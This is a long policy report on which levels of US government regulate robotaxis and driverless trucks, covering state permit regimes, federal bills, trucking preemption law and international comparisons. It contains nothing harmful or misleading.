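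Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower version of the bill on September 30, 2026. From July 2028, companies must let emergency officials shut down or move a car remotely, send a technician when officials ask, and tell cities when an outage affects their vehicles, according to SFCTA. Fines for blocking emergency crews go to local governments, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

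The California DMV's April 2026 rules gave cities ways to deal with a particular car or emergency, while the state still decides how many robotaxis there are and where and when they run. Local emergency officials can send a company an electronic order to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Since July 1, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A notice carries no fine, but it can lead the DMV to act.

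### Texas and the cities that still have a say

Much earlier, in 2017, Texas passed SB 2205, which barred cities, and even state agencies, from imposing their own regulations on the operation of automated vehicles. The law required little of companies beyond insurance, a recording device and a vehicle able to obey traffic law.

Austin's school district ran into this limit in 2025. Waymo cars had repeatedly passed its buses illegally while children were getting on or off, and the district asked the company to stop operating during those hours. Waymo declined, and the district could not force it to stop. Federal officials investigated the violations, and Waymo issued a recall to change its software.

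Texas added state oversight in 2025 with SB 2807, which requires a company to get authorization from the Texas DMV before it runs commercial vehicles with no human driver. The requirement began to apply in 2026, after the department wrote its rules. A company attests that its vehicles can follow traffic law and stop safely if the system fails, and it gives the state a plan for how emergency crews should handle them. The department can suspend or revoke the authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas's process is much lighter than California's, which requires a set number of test miles and a safety case before deployment. Both legislatures gave oversight to a state agency.

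Local approval matters more where no state law has removed it. Washington, DC, has no state above it, so its council answers only to Congress. One DC bill would cap fleets and charge companies 15 cents a mile. New York City requires its own testing permit in addition to the state's, and in August 2025 it allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars, each with a specialist behind the wheel. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans have drafted ordinances. City leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed ordinances that would ban driverless vehicles, Axios reported. Most of these measures are only proposals, and outside DC a state legislature could usually override them, as Texas did.

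Local opposition to robotaxis comes from fear of job losses as well as safety concerns. In UC San Diego research reported by Axios, people worried more about job losses than about safety, and 85% expected robotaxis to put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work. A city that banned robotaxis to protect drivers would be acting on its residents' preferences, as local control is meant to allow. But some residents would lose a service they want, and robotaxi companies would lose customers.

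### Blocked streets and the freeway ban

Between January 2023 and February 2024, San Francisco's fire department counted at least 85 incidents in which driverless cars hampered its work. The count does not show how much delay the cars caused or whether anyone was hurt as a result.

The problem continued after Cruise left the streets. In August 2025 a driverless car got stuck near an active grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. On December 20, 2025, a blackout hit San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie had no permit he could suspend, so he contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Cortese's office described about 1,500 stalled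 vehicles, but the Assembly's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, reported that somebody had to move more than 60 stalled vehicles. Still, when a company's cars all run the same software, hundreds can fail at once, which is hard for a fire department to plan for. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, warned developers about failures at emergency scenes.

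Earlier in 2026 Waymo suspended highway service and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company later resumed freeway rides. In November the California DMV banned its cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. After the ban, it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, including in states where the California DMV has no authority.

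Before April 2026, the DMV could not have imposed this kind of ban, because it could only suspend or revoke a whole permit. Waymo can ask the department to lift the ban by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem. In the meantime, its California cars can still use city streets.

The episode led local officials to ask again for more control. San Diego's transit board had voted 12–1 in January to oppose driverless service without local oversight, Times of San Diego (2026) reported, and had asked the state to restore communities' right to vote on it. The CPUC approved service there seven months later anyway. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar appeal to the commission from ride-hail workers and local officials. The freeway ban is weak evidence for local control, because freeways run through many cities and the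 state acted without any city's help. The stalled cars are better evidence, because San Francisco's officials saw that problem years before the state built tools for it.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to an analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

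Waymo produced this figure itself. Its published method divides the number of crashes the company must report to NHTSA by the miles its cars drove. It then estimates a rate for human drivers from police crash records in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because busy city streets have more crashes per mile than rural roads. A court rejected San Francisco's figure, which suggested that self-driving cars crash more often than people do, partly because the city had not allowed for such differences.

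The method also raises the human rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA has estimated at about a third of the total. This is reasonable, since Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but it affects the size of the result. Without the adjustment, the 100 human crashes would fall to about 68, and Waymo's 18 would be 74% fewer, which is still a large advantage. Deaths are harder to compare. At the national rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about three over this distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

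Robotaxis can have a low crash rate and still cause serious street blockages, because a car that stalls in front of a fire engine without hitting anything adds nothing to the injury figures. A cap on robotaxis could reduce the blockages, but if the 82% is roughly right, it would probably also cause some additional injuries, to the extent that riders took human-driven cars instead. A city that wants fewer stalled cars would do better with rules aimed at stalling, such as required response times, than with a limit on the fleet.

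### What the federal government controls

NHTSA sets safety standards, grants exemptions from them, oversees recalls and collects crash reports, but it does not decide where a robotaxi company may operate.

NHTSA wrote many of its safety standards on the assumption that a person would be driving, so exemptions matter most for companies whose vehicles have no place for a human driver. Amazon's Zoox builds one without a steering wheel. Federal law lets NHTSA exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer that can show an adequate level of safety. In August 2025 the agency gave Zoox a narrower exemption for demonstrations, which let it carry members of the public but not run an ordinary paid service. Zoox also applied for the broader exemption it needed to run a paid service.

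State rules can pose the same difficulty. California's inspection rules for passenger carriers cover windshield wipers, rear-view mirrors and speedometers, which Zoox's vehicle also lacks. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, would make clear that a company needs no state exemption for missing equipment if neither state nor federal law requires the vehicle to have it. Without this coordination, a company with a federal exemption might still need one from the state.

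NHTSA collects crash reports from every state. Between 2021 and mid-2026, driverless vehicle companies reported 218 injury crashes, 183 of them minor, and two deaths. Recalls also apply nationwide, but they can lag behind the fault. Waymo issued two recalls at the end of November 2026, and one still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

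### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

Representative Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. It would forbid the sale of an automated vehicle unless the manufacturer had prepared a safety case. The safety case would have to show, among other things, that the system can respond to emergency vehicles and school buses and comply with state and local traffic laws. The manufacturer would keep it and give it to NHTSA on request. California, by contrast, requires a safety case as part of its permit process, before the cars go into service.

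Under the preemption clause in U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), no state or city could enforce a law that does either of these things:

- prohibits, "in whole or in part", a manufacturer with a safety case from making, selling, importing or introducing an automated vehicle into interstate commerce;
- requires companies to report to the state or city the crashes that a new federal database would cover.

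A state could still enforce a requirement identical to the federal one, and injured people could still sue. The bill also leaves states and cities their authority over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment.

It is unclear whether California's permits would survive. The clause does not mention operating a vehicle, so a state could argue that a permit to carry passengers governs the use of its roads, not sales. Waymo could answer that it runs its own fleet, so a refused permit keeps its vehicles out of commerce "in part". A charge per mile like the one in the DC bill looks safer, since it could count as congestion management. Outright bans like those leaders in Boston and Seattle have proposed would be the least likely to survive.

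California's DMV requires companies to send it crash data in the federal format and would keep requiring this even if the federal government stopped. Under the bill's clause on crash reports, the state could probably keep only a reporting rule identical to the federal one. State and local agencies could get data from the federal database, but they would have to protect whatever companies had marked as confidential. The database would cover serious crashes, including those with a death, a trip to the hospital or an inflated airbag. It would not cover incidents without a crash, such as a car blocking an ambulance, so states could go on collecting reports of those.

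The bill would also help companies like Zoox. NHTSA could no longer require manual controls in a vehicle built only for driverless operation, as long as a passenger could order it to stop safely and then get out.

A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11, but it had not become law by July 2026, so the states' permit systems and their limits on cities remained in force.

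## Who has governed driverless trucks?

Driverless trucks, which usually run on highways between cities, need each state's permission to use its roads, as robotaxis do. The federal government has a larger role with trucks because it has regulated how trucking companies operate since the 1930s, while for ordinary cars it mainly regulates design. A driverless truck that crosses a state line is subject to federal rules written for human truckers as well as the rules of every state on its route.

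### One load from Fort Worth to Phoenix

Aurora Innovation, a developer of driverless trucks, operates between Fort Worth and Phoenix, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*. The trip is about 1,000 miles, with roughly 600 in Texas, 160 in New Mexico and 240 in Arizona. If a truck makes it with nobody in the cab, these are the main rules that apply:

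| Rule | Who sets it | Does it change at a state line? |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration, insurance, inspections, drivers' hours | Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) | No |
| Brakes, lights and other equipment on a new truck | NHTSA | No |
| Weight on Interstate highways | Congress, at 80,000 pounds for most trucks | Rarely |
| Trailer length on major highways | Congress sets a length that states must allow | Sometimes, above that length |
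| Permission to drive with nobody aboard | Each state | Yes |
| Speed limits and other traffic law | Each state | Yes |
| Registration fees and fuel tax | Each state | The rates change, but the company files in one state |

Companies want this route because of the limits on drivers' hours. The trip takes nearly 17 hours at 60 miles an hour. Federal rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off, so one person can't legally make the trip in a single run, but a driverless truck can. In 2018, FMCSA took the position that its safety rules do not require a human driver.

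Federal equipment rules also leave states little room. When a federal vehicle safety standard is in effect, a state may set its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one (Duke University, 2021), so Arizona can't require different brakes. Aurora's trucks keep the steering wheel and driver's seat, so they don't need the exemptions that Zoox does for its robotaxi.

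The states matter most in granting permission to drive. Texas now requires state authorization for all commercial driverless vehicles. In New Mexico, another developer, Kodiak, already hauls oil-field sand. Arizona asks Aurora to file a plan for how police should deal with the truck. If any of the three states refused permission, Aurora would have to put a driver aboard for that stretch or go around the state.

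### Three state safety rules that failed in the Supreme Court

State safety rules have disrupted interstate freight before. In three cases, the Supreme Court struck down such a rule under the Dormant Commerce Clause, even though Congress had passed no law that clearly overrode it.

*Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945) concerned a 1912 Arizona law that limited passenger trains to 14 cars and freight trains to 70. The state argued that longer trains injured workers, because the slack between cars adds up and can jolt people at the rear. But about 93% of the freight traffic in Arizona and 95% of the passenger traffic was interstate. The law made the Southern Pacific run over 30% more trains in the state, and it cost the two railroads crossing Arizona about $1 million a year.

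The law also affected trains outside Arizona. Railroads had to break up long trains before the border and reassemble them on the other side. Suitable yards weren't always close to the border, so Arizona's limit governed freight trains as far east as El Paso, Texas. The Court ruled against Arizona 7–2. It accepted the trial court's finding that the law did little or nothing to improve safety overall, because running more trains meant more accidents, including at road crossings.

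In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down an Illinois law requiring trucks to have curved mudguards. At least 45 other states allowed the ordinary straight flap, and Arkansas required it. Fitting the curved guards cost a modest $30 or more per vehicle. The bigger problem was that a trailer running between Illinois and Arkansas would need different mudguards in each state, and changing them took two to four hours. Trucking companies also routinely handed trailers to one another, so a company that never drove in Illinois might have to refit its trailers because a partner did. The trial court found that the curved guard had no safety advantage and created hazards of its own, such as trapping heat around the brakes.

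*Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) concerned Iowa's ban on most 65-foot double trailers, in which one tractor pulls two short trailers. Neighboring states allowed them. To cross Iowa, Consolidated had to use smaller trucks, pull the two trailers through one at a time, or drive around the state. This cost the company about $2 million a year and the industry about $12.6 million. Iowa argued that the longer trucks were more dangerous, but the trial court found them as safe as the 55-foot single trailers that Iowa allowed. Iowa had also let cities on its border adopt the neighboring state's limits, which weakened its claim that the ban was for safety.

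Iowa lost 6–3, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Four weighed the safety benefit against the burden on commerce and found the benefit illusory. Two others thought Iowa had acted to keep through traffic off its roads. The three dissenters would have left the decision to the legislature. Congress soon made the issue less important with a 1982 law requiring states to admit twin trailers on Interstates and other major highways.

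A law requiring a human in every driverless truck would burden companies much as the law in *Southern Pacific* did, since they would have to put a driver aboard before the border. It would probably be easier to defend, though. In all three cases, the trial court had evidence that the state's rule did little for safety. Driverless trucks have a much shorter record than double trailers had in 1981, so a state could plausibly argue that a human on board still prevents some crashes. The Court has also since become more reluctant to weigh a state law's burdens against its benefits.

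### How a federal agency can set aside a stricter state rule

Congress gave the trucking industry another way to challenge state rules in the Motor Carrier Safety Act of 1984. Under § 31141 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation reviews state laws on commercial truck safety and compares them with the federal rules. FMCSA does this on the Secretary's behalf. The result depends on how the two compare:

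- If the state rule has the same effect as the federal one, the state may enforce it.
- If the state rule is less strict, the state may not enforce it.
- If the state rule is stricter or adds something, the state may enforce it unless the agency finds that it has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule, or would unreasonably burden interstate commerce.

A federal truck rule is therefore a minimum that states may exceed unless the agency makes one of those three findings. When the agency assesses the burden on commerce, it may consider the combined effect of similar laws in other states. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Southern Pacific*, where it worried about what would happen if every state set its own limit on train length.

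California's rules on breaks are the best-known example. Employers there, in trucking and most other industries, must give workers a 30-minute meal break if they work more than five hours, a second one if they work more than ten, and ten minutes of rest for about every four hours. A driver who works 12 hours gets two meal breaks and three rests, or 90 minutes in all, although the driver and employer can agree to skip the second meal break. In 2018, the federal rule required long-haul drivers to take one 30-minute break within eight hours of starting work if they wanted to keep driving.

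In 2008 a group of trucking companies asked FMCSA to set the California rules aside. The agency refused because the rules covered nearly every employer in the state and so were not laws "on commercial motor vehicle safety". Ten years later the American Trucking Associations and an association of specialized carriers made the same request. More than 120 organizations commented and split about evenly. This time the agency decided that the rules concerned truck safety when applied to truck drivers. FMCSA's *California's Meal and Rest Break Rules for Commercial Motor Vehicle Drivers* (2018) found against California on all three grounds, any one of which would have been enough to set the rules aside.

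FMCSA's finding on safety rests on a generous reading of the statute. Congress wrote that a stricter rule fails if it has "no safety benefit", but FMCSA concluded that California's rules had no benefits beyond those the federal rules already provided. Under that reading, a state rule that makes drivers safer can still fail if the agency thinks federal rules achieve as much.

The order applied only to cargo truck drivers subject to the federal limits on hours. California could still enforce its break rules for warehouse workers and for many drivers on short local routes. In *Dilts v. Penske Logistics*, 349 delivery drivers and installers sued over missed breaks. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that a different federal law, on trucking prices, routes and services, did not displace California's rules for them. The federal government had supported that result but said the answer might differ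 for long-haul drivers.

In 2020, the agency extended its decision to passenger vehicles and to Washington State's break rules. It later asked for comments on petitions to waive those decisions, as FMCSA's *California and Washington Meal and Rest Break Rules* explains. The same statute can therefore produce opposite results as the agency's leadership changes. The 2018 order survived in court partly because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice called Chevron deference. The law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* notes that this deference is now gone. If FMCSA used § 31141 against a state's driverless-truck law, it would have to persuade judges that its reading of the statute was correct.

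### Sharing fees by the mile

States can also make many different rules easier to follow by agreeing on how to administer them. Every state charges trucks for using its roads, mainly through registration fees and fuel taxes. A truck that serves several states could have to pay a full registration fee in each one. To avoid this, the 48 contiguous states and ten Canadian provinces belong to the International Registration Plan, under which a company registers in its home state and pays each state a share of that state's fee based on the miles it drives there.

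Suppose a truck drives only between Fort Worth and Phoenix, and suppose the full annual fee is $1,000 in Texas, $500 in New Mexico and $1,500 in Arizona. These amounts, and the tax rates below, are invented. The truck does 60% of its miles in Texas, 16% in New Mexico and 24% in Arizona, so it owes:

(0.60 × $1,000) + (0.16 × $500) + (0.24 × $1,500) = $600 + $80 + $360 = $1,040

Paying all three states in full would cost $3,000.

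The International Fuel Tax Agreement deals with a similar problem. A trucking company could buy all the fuel for a trip in the state with the lowest tax and burn much of it elsewhere. Under the agreement, the company owes tax to each state where it burns the fuel. On the 1,000-mile trip, a truck that gets 8 miles to the gallon burns 75 gallons in Texas, 20 in New Mexico and 30 in Arizona. At rates of 20, 25 and 30 cents a gallon, the company owes Texas $15, New Mexico $5 and Arizona $9, or $29 in total. If it bought all 125 gallons in Texas, it has already paid $25 there. It sends Texas another $4, and Texas keeps $15 and passes $14 to the other two states.

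Each state still chooses its own rates, but the states have standardized the paperwork, which lowers the cost of complying with each additional state's rules. In 1991 Congress encouraged states to take part by setting a 1996 deadline, after which states that had not joined the agreements would lose much of their power to apply their own registration and fuel-tax systems to interstate trucks. Congress did not set the fees or take over collecting them. New Mexico also taxes heavy trucks by weight and distance, which the agreements don't cover.

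States can easily split a fee, since one state can accept 16% of it, but they can't split permission to drive without a human in the same way. They could still share the work of evaluating a driving system, as they share the work of collecting fuel tax, and then each make its own decision.

### The warning-triangle dispute

Sometimes a federal rule has been the obstacle to driverless trucks. When a truck stops on a highway, its driver must set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes, which is impossible if nobody is aboard.

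In 2023 Aurora and Waymo's trucking division, which has since closed, asked FMCSA to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead of roadside devices, and submitted studies showing that other drivers reacted to both in much the same way. The Biden administration refused, and the companies sued. In October 2025 Aurora settled with the Trump administration and received a limited waiver, as Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* describes. Aurora must collect safety data, and FMCSA has to renew the waiver every three months. Other companies have to apply for their own waivers, and a later administration could revoke any of them.

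The triangle rule was probably not the de facto ban that Reason, a libertarian magazine, called it, because Aurora began its autonomous runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, five months before the waiver. A company could also comply by keeping staff close enough to reach a stopped truck in time. But doing that over 1,000 miles would be expensive and would cancel much of the saving from removing the driver.

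Texas had welcomed driverless trucks since 2017, but it couldn't waive a federal rule for a truck crossing into New Mexico. If the triangles do little for safety, the rule raised the cost of driverless trucking in every state for little benefit. The magazine argued that the evidence for the triangles had always been weak, and pointed out that the agency announced its own study of them after refusing the waiver.

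### California's weight limit and the campaign for human drivers

Until April 2026, California did not let companies test or deploy self-driving vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more on its public roads. Companies could carry passengers in robotaxis in San Francisco but could not test a heavy self-driving truck, even with a safety driver. A truck could drive itself from Fort Worth to the California border, but a human would have to drive it from there to Los Angeles. Many developers tested in Texas instead.

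The California DMV's April 2026 rules ended the ban and put heavy trucks through the same stages of testing and deployment as robotaxis. Heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each testing stage, ten times the requirement for robotaxis. Ten trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would need about six months per stage. Jenkins reported that by August, Aurora, Kodiak and Gatik, which runs driverless box trucks for retailers, had permits to test with a safety driver.

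The Teamsters union sued the DMV that month, arguing that the department had not properly assessed the economic effects of the new rules or given the public enough chance to comment. The union called driverless trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which represents the developers, described the suit as an attempt to undermine the DMV's authority.

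The union has also promoted "driver-in" bills, which would require a human in the cab. The governors of California and Colorado have each vetoed such bills twice. Similar bills failed in 2025 in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas. In 2026 the Alaska House passed one unanimously, but it stalled in the state senate. Iowa did not pass a narrower bill to require a driver for hazardous loads, and Alabama did not pass one to ban driverless oversized loads.

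These bills have some public support. In a March 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter road-safety laws, 85% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless trucks. But a University of Illinois study estimated that driverless trucks could cut transportation costs by 35%. Much of that saving would go to shippers and consumers in other states, while a state's own truckers would bear the job losses, so a state may be too willing to require drivers.

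### The BUILD America 250 Act

About 35 states allow some form of driverless truck testing or deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026). Fong, a California Republican, calls the state rules a "confusing patchwork". His truck provisions became part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a highway and transit bill that would create the first federal framework for driverless trucks.

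The framework would cover commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, along with those that carry many passengers or hazardous materials. Most robotaxis are lighter than that and fall outside it. These are its main provisions for trucks:

- **Safety case.** A manufacturer would certify that its truck meets a new federal standard, and its safety case would have to show that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard.
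- **Responsibility.** The manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck would normally take on the duties of a human driver while the system drives.
- **Human presence.** Vehicles that mainly carry children, and those that carry hazardous materials requiring warning placards, would need a person aboard.
- **Remote staff.** Remote drivers and assistants would have to hold a commercial license and work from the United States.
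- **Warning beacons.** Trucks could use cab-mounted beacons in place of triangles, with no need for a waiver.

The requirement for a human on school buses and hazardous loads fits awkwardly with the rest. Sidley raises the possibility that if a manufacturer has shown its truck is as safe as one with a human driver, keeping the human may add cost without making anyone safer. Lawmakers might reasonably answer that a safety case can be wrong, and that mistakes matter more when a vehicle carries children or explosives.

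Independent truckers doubt the manufacturers' certification. *Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking* (Marquette, 2026) reported that Collin Long of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association said his group doesn't "really trust" the manufacturers. Ordinary federal vehicle standards also rely on manufacturers' own certification, but they set specific requirements that the government can test. A safety case covers a whole system, and checking it takes much more expertise. A committee that includes labor, industry, police, insurers and safety advocates would advise the Department of Transportation on the safety case standard.

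The BUILD America 250 Act goes less far in overriding state law than its sponsor's earlier proposal, the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (Office of Rep. Vince Fong, 2025), which would have directly preempted state laws that require a human in a driverless truck. Fong's office later described the 2026 provisions in similar terms, as a federal framework over such laws. But the committee's summary, *ANS to H.R. 8870, BUILD America 250 Act* (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee), describes a smaller change, which makes sure that § 31141 covers trucks with automated driving systems. The bill also lacks the SELF DRIVE Act's direct ban on certain state laws.

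Under that approach, a state's driver-in law would stay in force until FMCSA acted against it. The agency would first have to decide that the law concerned truck safety, which a state could dispute if it had passed the law to protect jobs. It would then have to find that the law had no safety benefit, was incompatible with federal rules or unreasonably burdened interstate commerce. The last might be the easiest to show, since the agency could count the combined effect of similar laws in several states. The state could challenge the decision in court. FMCSA has rarely used this power, so a national standard could coexist with driver-in laws for years unless the agency used it more aggressively.

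The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the bill 62–2 on May 22, 2026, with one member of each party opposed. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes that committee vote, and the full House had not passed the bill. By early August the Senate had not published its own version, and other House committees still had work to do, according to Roads & Bridges' *Senate Proposes IIJA Extension as Congress Buys More Time*.

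The existing highway law was due to expire on September 30, so Congress passed a stopgap that extended current programs to December 11. The Senate approved it 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov’t Funding*. The president signed it on September 2. At the end of November, Congress was still trying to avoid a government shutdown on the new deadline and had many other bills to finish, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026).

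As of early December, the BUILD America 250 Act had not become law. If the current Congress ends in January without passing it, the next one will need a new bill. Representative Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee after his party's gains in the midterm elections, has said he would not start from scratch. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that transportation reform groups want him to abandon the current text, mainly because of its spending on highways. The driverless-truck provisions therefore depend on a much larger argument about roads and transit. Until Congress settles it, a driverless truck leaving Fort Worth needs separate permission from Texas, New Mexico and Arizona.

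## Did crossing boundaries decide who got authority over driverless vehicles?

Mostly it did not, at least not directly. The hypothesis is that the more a vehicle crosses boundaries, the higher the level of government that oversees it. A robotaxi that stays in one city should answer to the city, and a truck that runs from Fort Worth to Phoenix should answer to the federal government. Six cases, sorted by where a single machine usually travels, give a first check:

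| System | Where it usually travels | Level the hypothesis points to | Level that decides whether it may run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi in Texas | One city | City | City |
| Uber or Lyft car in Texas | One city | City | State |
| Robotaxi in California or Texas | One metropolitan area | City or region | State |
| Robotaxi in Shenzhen, China | One city | City | City |
| Driverless truck, Fort Worth to Phoenix | Three states | Nation | Each state |
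| Small drone in a Boston suburb | One neighborhood | City | Nation |

Only two of the six cases fit. The six are not a random sample, so the count means little, but the mismatches go in both directions. The level of government that oversees the truck is lower than its route suggests, and the level that oversees the drone is much higher. Changing how far a machine must travel before the next level takes over would not fix both.

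The hypothesis fits the rules for trucking companies better, because crossing a state line decides whose limit on driving hours applies. Texas lets a driver on an in-state haul drive for 12 hours, while the federal limit for interstate work is 11. The federal limit also applies to a truck that never leaves Texas if its load is on the way to another state.

The hypothesis fits better if crossing boundaries includes supply and control as well as movement. Waymo's software serves many cities and its remote staff work in other states, which would help explain why cities don't control its cars. However, almost all software crosses boundaries in this sense, so the broader hypothesis would put nearly everything under national control, and no federal agency decides where robotaxis or driverless trucks may run.

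### Uber and Lyft set the precedent

Taxis and ride-hailing cars make the same trips on the same streets. Cities regulate taxis in Texas and most other states, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017). By May 2017, however, 37 states had overridden some or all local authority over ride-hailing. Crossing boundaries cannot explain this difference, since the trips are equally local.

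Lobbying may explain who got authority. The Nation reported that Uber had 370 active lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. That year Austin's voters kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft left the city. They came back after the Texas legislature replaced local rules with statewide ones in 2017. According to Mobility Lab, a similar bill failed in Oregon after people learned that Uber had used a program to evade regulators in Portland by sending them ghost cars and canceling their rides. Trips in Portland are as local as trips in Austin, so politics probably explains the different outcomes.

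The best-known account of this campaign, the National Employment Law Project's *Uber State Interference* (2018), comes from a workers' advocacy group and is plainly hostile to the companies. Political scientists reached a similar conclusion about who won. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018), Collier, Dubal and Carter describe a pattern in which Uber first disregarded the taxi rules and then obtained separate rules on terms it found acceptable. Uber often won these rules by mobilizing customers and drivers, many of whom wanted the service, so the lobbying partly reflected what residents preferred.

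Statewide rules also spare companies from learning different rules in every city, but that was a weak reason for them in Texas. The Texas A&M researchers noted that ride-hailing companies were already complying with local rules in dozens of Texas cities, and that it wasn't clear those rules had slowed their growth much.

In its 2017 session, the Texas legislature overrode Austin's ride-hailing rules and barred cities from regulating automated vehicles. NACTO expects existing ride-hailing law to shape new robotaxi rules in other states and advises cities to check whether the legal definitions already cover driverless cars.

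Lobbying can't be the whole explanation, because the driverless vehicle industry has asked Congress for a national law since 2017 without getting one. Unions also helped stall bills to broaden the use of driverless vehicles in at least eight states in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). A Teamsters spokesperson demanded "a right for local communities to determine their own regulations", but the union backs statewide bills requiring a human driver in trucks. Both sides seem to favor whichever level of government is most likely to agree with them.

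### Old licensing powers explain more

Governments tend to regulate new machines with the powers they already have. States license drivers, and a robotaxi's software does the work of a driver. California's utilities commission gained authority over robotaxis in the same way, as an addition to the passenger carriers it already licensed.

A model state law from 2019 deliberately relies on vehicle registration, which every state already does, so it requires no new agency. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law creates an "automated driving provider", a company that declares itself to the state and becomes the legal driver of its vehicles. The state can register an automated vehicle only if a provider has taken responsibility for it.

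Crossing boundaries did matter when governments created some of these older powers. Washington State refused a man a permit to run a passenger line between Portland and Seattle because the route already had enough service. In *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), the Supreme Court held that the state could not refuse a permit for that reason. States therefore had little control over interstate carriers, and Congress filled the gap with the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. The resulting federal authority over interstate carriers now applies to driverless trucks.

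Crossing state lines does not seem to have decided who got authority over driverless vehicles. Robotaxis have turned out to be mostly metropolitan and driverless trucks have begun to run between states, but the states still decide whether either may operate. In *Advisory Nonpreemption*, Light (2017) thought authority might shift as the vehicles' reach became clear. She noted that cars that drive well in Nevada might fail in Maine's snow, which could make them a local matter. But if they often crossed state lines, differing state rules might themselves cause crashes. In 2016 NHTSA had claimed authority over automated vehicles without displacing the states, and planned to revisit the question later. Light defended this as a way to keep the division of power flexible while the technology was uncertain.

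Expertise justifies giving a level of government authority better than it explains which level has it. It helps explain federal authority over vehicle design, where NHTSA has long experience, although Mark Fagan of Harvard told The Regulatory Review that the agency would need more expertise in automated driving. NHTSA acknowledged in December 2024 that the data and methods for comprehensive safety standards did not yet exist, according to Buckley and colleagues. Expertise does not explain what happened in Texas, where the 2017 law took authority from cities without giving any state agency the job of checking the vehicles.

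State legislatures could take authority over driverless vehicles because American cities have a weak legal position. A city with constitutionally protected power over its streets could have resisted. But that weakness doesn't explain why a legislature takes authority over one service and leaves another alone. Texas, for example, could also take authority over taxis from its cities, but it hasn't.

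### The same kind of car in four countries

Germany's system starts with a national law of 2021. Kizilirmak (2026), in *Robotaxis in Deutschland*, lists four requirements for a commercial robotaxi service:

1. The Federal Motor Transport Authority, known as the KBA, grants an operating permit for the vehicle.
2. The responsible state authority approves the area where it will run.
3. The vehicle is registered, which requires both earlier approvals and liability insurance.
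4. The company obtains a passenger-transport license.

Autobahn GmbH, the federally owned company that runs Germany's motorways, can give the approval in step 2 for those roads, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024). Authority there depends on who owns the road. A human technical supervisor must also monitor the vehicle and deactivate it if it gets into difficulty, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*.

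A service area can be much smaller than a state. MOIA (2026), a ride-pooling company owned by Volkswagen, announced a pilot in Hamburg that covers parts of three districts, with up to ten vehicles and a safety operator aboard each. Because Hamburg is both a city and a state, its city government can approve a service area there. In Munich, where Waymo plans to start, that power belongs to Bavaria, a state of 13 million people, though the cars may travel just as far in both cities.

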